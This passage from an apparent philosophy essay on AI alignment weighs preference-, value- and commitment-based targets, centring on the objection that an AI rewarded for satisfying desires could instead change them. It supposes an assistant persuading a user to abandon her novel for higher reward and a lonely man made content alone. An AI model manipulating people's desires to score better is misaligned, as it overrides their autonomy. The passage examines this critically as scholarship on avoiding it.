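All these proposals face the objection that a system told to satisfy people's values could do so by changing those values. Suppose a lonely man wants friends. A system could help him find some, or it could make him content to be alone, which might be easier. If the system is scored on how many of his desires are satisfied a year from now, either result would count equally.

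Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar problem with an assistant that adds up rewards across tasks. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.9 for each day it spends writing a user's emails and 0.5 for each day it helps with her novel. It would earn 90 for 100 days of emails but only 50 for 100 days of work on the novel, so it would get more reward by persuading her to give up the novel.

The objection applies mainly to systems that plan over long periods. A chatbot whose raters judge one answer at a time has much less incentive to change what people want. But recommendation systems may already have a related effect. Edelman and colleagues argue that systems designed to keep people on a platform can trap them in compulsive scrolling, which a preference model then treats as what they want.

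One solution is to go by what people want now. The lonely man wants friends, so making him content without them wouldn't give him what he wants. But a system that went only by his present desires might also stop him from growing out of them. And where people have no present desires, the system would have nothing to go by. A student who hasn't decided between two careers has no preference that would be frustrated if a system steered her towards one.

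The commitment account seems to protect people better against manipulation, because some commitments include a refusal to let anyone remove them. Perpetua would have rejected a pill that made her happy to sacrifice to the gods, so a system that respected her commitment would not slip it into her food. But if engineers told a system to maximise the number of commitments people keep, it could give everyone easy ones, such as a vow never to leave home. People might endorse these vows wholeheartedly, so Frankfurt's test of endorsement wouldn't detect the manipulation.

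To avoid manipulating people, the system would have to treat their commitments as a limit on what it may do to them, not as something to maximise. A preference theorist could adopt the same limit and forbid the system to alter people's preferences without their consent. The limit blocks manipulation whether it protects commitments or preferences. It also needs a definition of "alter", since any good argument may change someone's mind. A limit that forbade all persuasion would protect a terrorist's convictions as firmly as Perpetua's.

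### Why engineers still use preferences

Preferences are much easier to collect than values. Ben may be unable to define honesty, but he can say in a few seconds which of two answers is better, and engineers can check whether their model predicts his next choice. Li notes that economists have long used the satisfaction of preferences as a stand-in for welfare. Overvold's father is a counterexample, but a person asking for help with a recipe isn't sacrificing herself, and the answer she prefers is probably better for her.

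Training on preferences isn't neutral about what is good, though it may seem to be. As Edelman and colleagues point out, someone has to choose the questions, and that choice reflects assumptions about what is worth caring about. But the rater still chooses her answer, whereas a thick model can exclude that answer because it doesn't count as a value.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that a process for finding people's values should leave out acquiring wealth because it is only a means to other things. Claudia, the anxious attorney, might disagree, since wealth is among the things she values most. They also want to filter out political slogans, which may express loyalty to a group rather than a personal value. But for some of the fighters at Kudilah, an independent Kurdistan mattered more than their own families. An interviewer could ask them what lies behind the slogan, as Klingefjord and colleagues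 recommend, but might then replace the cause they would die for with a milder value that they share with their enemies.
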